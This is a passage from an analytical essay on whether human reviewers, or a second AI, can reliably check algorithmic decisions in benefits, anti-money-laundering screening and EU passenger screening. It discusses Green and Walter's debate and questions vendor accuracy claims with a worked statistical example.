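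The gap that Green describes still exists. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated a system that flags possible mistakes in American food benefits for staff to check. The simulation assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. Chohlas-Wood discloses this assumption and tests other values, which is reasonable in a simulation. Under Green's proposal, a state would have to measure this rate before using such a system on real families.

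Walter replies to Green that governments should improve human review instead of abandoning it, and cites the call workers in Allegheny County who overruled many faulty scores. The reply is slightly unfair, because Green writes that the right response is not simply to abandon oversight. Both want agencies to test human oversight first. Walter's basic test compares actual results with those that would have followed without human intervention.

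Green and Walter disagree about what should happen when reviewers fail the test. Green would keep the algorithm out of the decision. Walter would stop relying on the reviewer and, in some cases, limit or prohibit human oversight, which could leave the decision to the algorithm alone. Green's approach is safer when the algorithm is unreliable, but Walter's makes more sense when the algorithm is accurate and reviewers mostly add mistakes, as they may at a passport gate where nearly every match is right.

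Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms also looks too broad now. The readers in the GEMINI study rejected about 96% of the AI's additional flags, and the British arbitrators removed almost three-quarters of the false alarms. Because these were trained people who could inspect the image themselves, the results support Green's demand for evidence about each use more than his general pessimism.

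### Review for other reasons

Another reply to Green is that review has purposes besides accuracy, such as letting people contest a decision and making someone responsible for it. Green accepts much of this. He notes that decisions involving ethical judgement and context call for a human decision maker, and that automation can keep people from inspecting and challenging a decision.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. An agency can keep a caseworker to hear the claimant's side while admitting that she will not catch most of the software's errors. But then it must not treat her as a protection against those errors, and the software must be accurate enough without her. Green's objection applies when an agency uses the caseworker's presence to excuse a high error rate.

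A law that names a reviewer as the person responsible may create the scapegoat that Green describes. An agency can reduce this risk by holding the official who approved the system accountable for its known error rate, and the reviewer accountable only for mistakes that the evidence in the file would have revealed.

Money an agency spends on individual hearings cannot go toward better data or more accurate software, so hearings make most sense before serious decisions.

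### Could a second AI do the review?

Companies already sell AI agents that review alerts. *Castellum.AI Cuts AML Alert Review by 83%* (Cross, 2026) reports that Castellum.AI's Arbiter agent can close about 95% of sanctions and money-laundering alerts without a person. The agent gathers information about the customer, applies the bank's rules and records how it reached its decision.

An AI reviewer has advantages over a human one. It does not get tired or fear for its job, and it can spend as much time on the thousandth alert as on the first. Many payment alerts concern mistaken identity, where the reviewer mainly has to compare names, birth dates and addresses. The MIT figures also suggest that giving a person the final word can make a strong model's answers less accurate.

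Independent results for payment alerts are hard to find. The 95% comes from Castellum.AI's own tests and measures the share of alerts the agent closes, whether or not it closes them correctly. A program that closed 95% of alerts at random would score the same. Suppose a bank has 100,000 alerts a year, 1,000 of them real, and the agent closes 95,000. If an auditor rechecks 300 closed alerts and finds no real case, then by the rule of three there could still be up to about 950 real cases among the closed alerts, nearly all of the bank's 1,000. The auditor would have to recheck about 30,000, again finding no real case, to lower that limit to about ten.

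The second AI may also make the same mistakes as the first. If both learned from the same bank's past decisions, both will have learned the investigators' errors. An AI reviewer can also rely too much on other tools. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether language models that look for security flaws in software do this when another program gives them assurances. The proposed remedies resemble those for people, such as having the model commit to an answer before it sees the other tool's result. Giving the second AI different data would probably help more than using a different model. For example, an agent that obtains a copy of the will can clear the Ohio schoolteacher's inheritance, while one that only rereads her account history will find the same unusual payment.

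For air passengers, EU law rules out an AI reviewer, however accurate, because the PNR Directive requires review "by non-automated means". A passenger information unit might run a second program before it treats a result as a match, but that program would be part of the automated screening. The court's ban on self-learning criteria would therefore apply to it, and a person would still have to review any matches that remained.

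An AI could also help the human reviewer by collecting evidence, for instance by finding that a flagged passenger's booking belongs to a group of 30. The reviewer could check this in the booking itself. If the AI instead recommended confirming or rejecting the flag, the reviewer would again see an answer before forming their own judgment.
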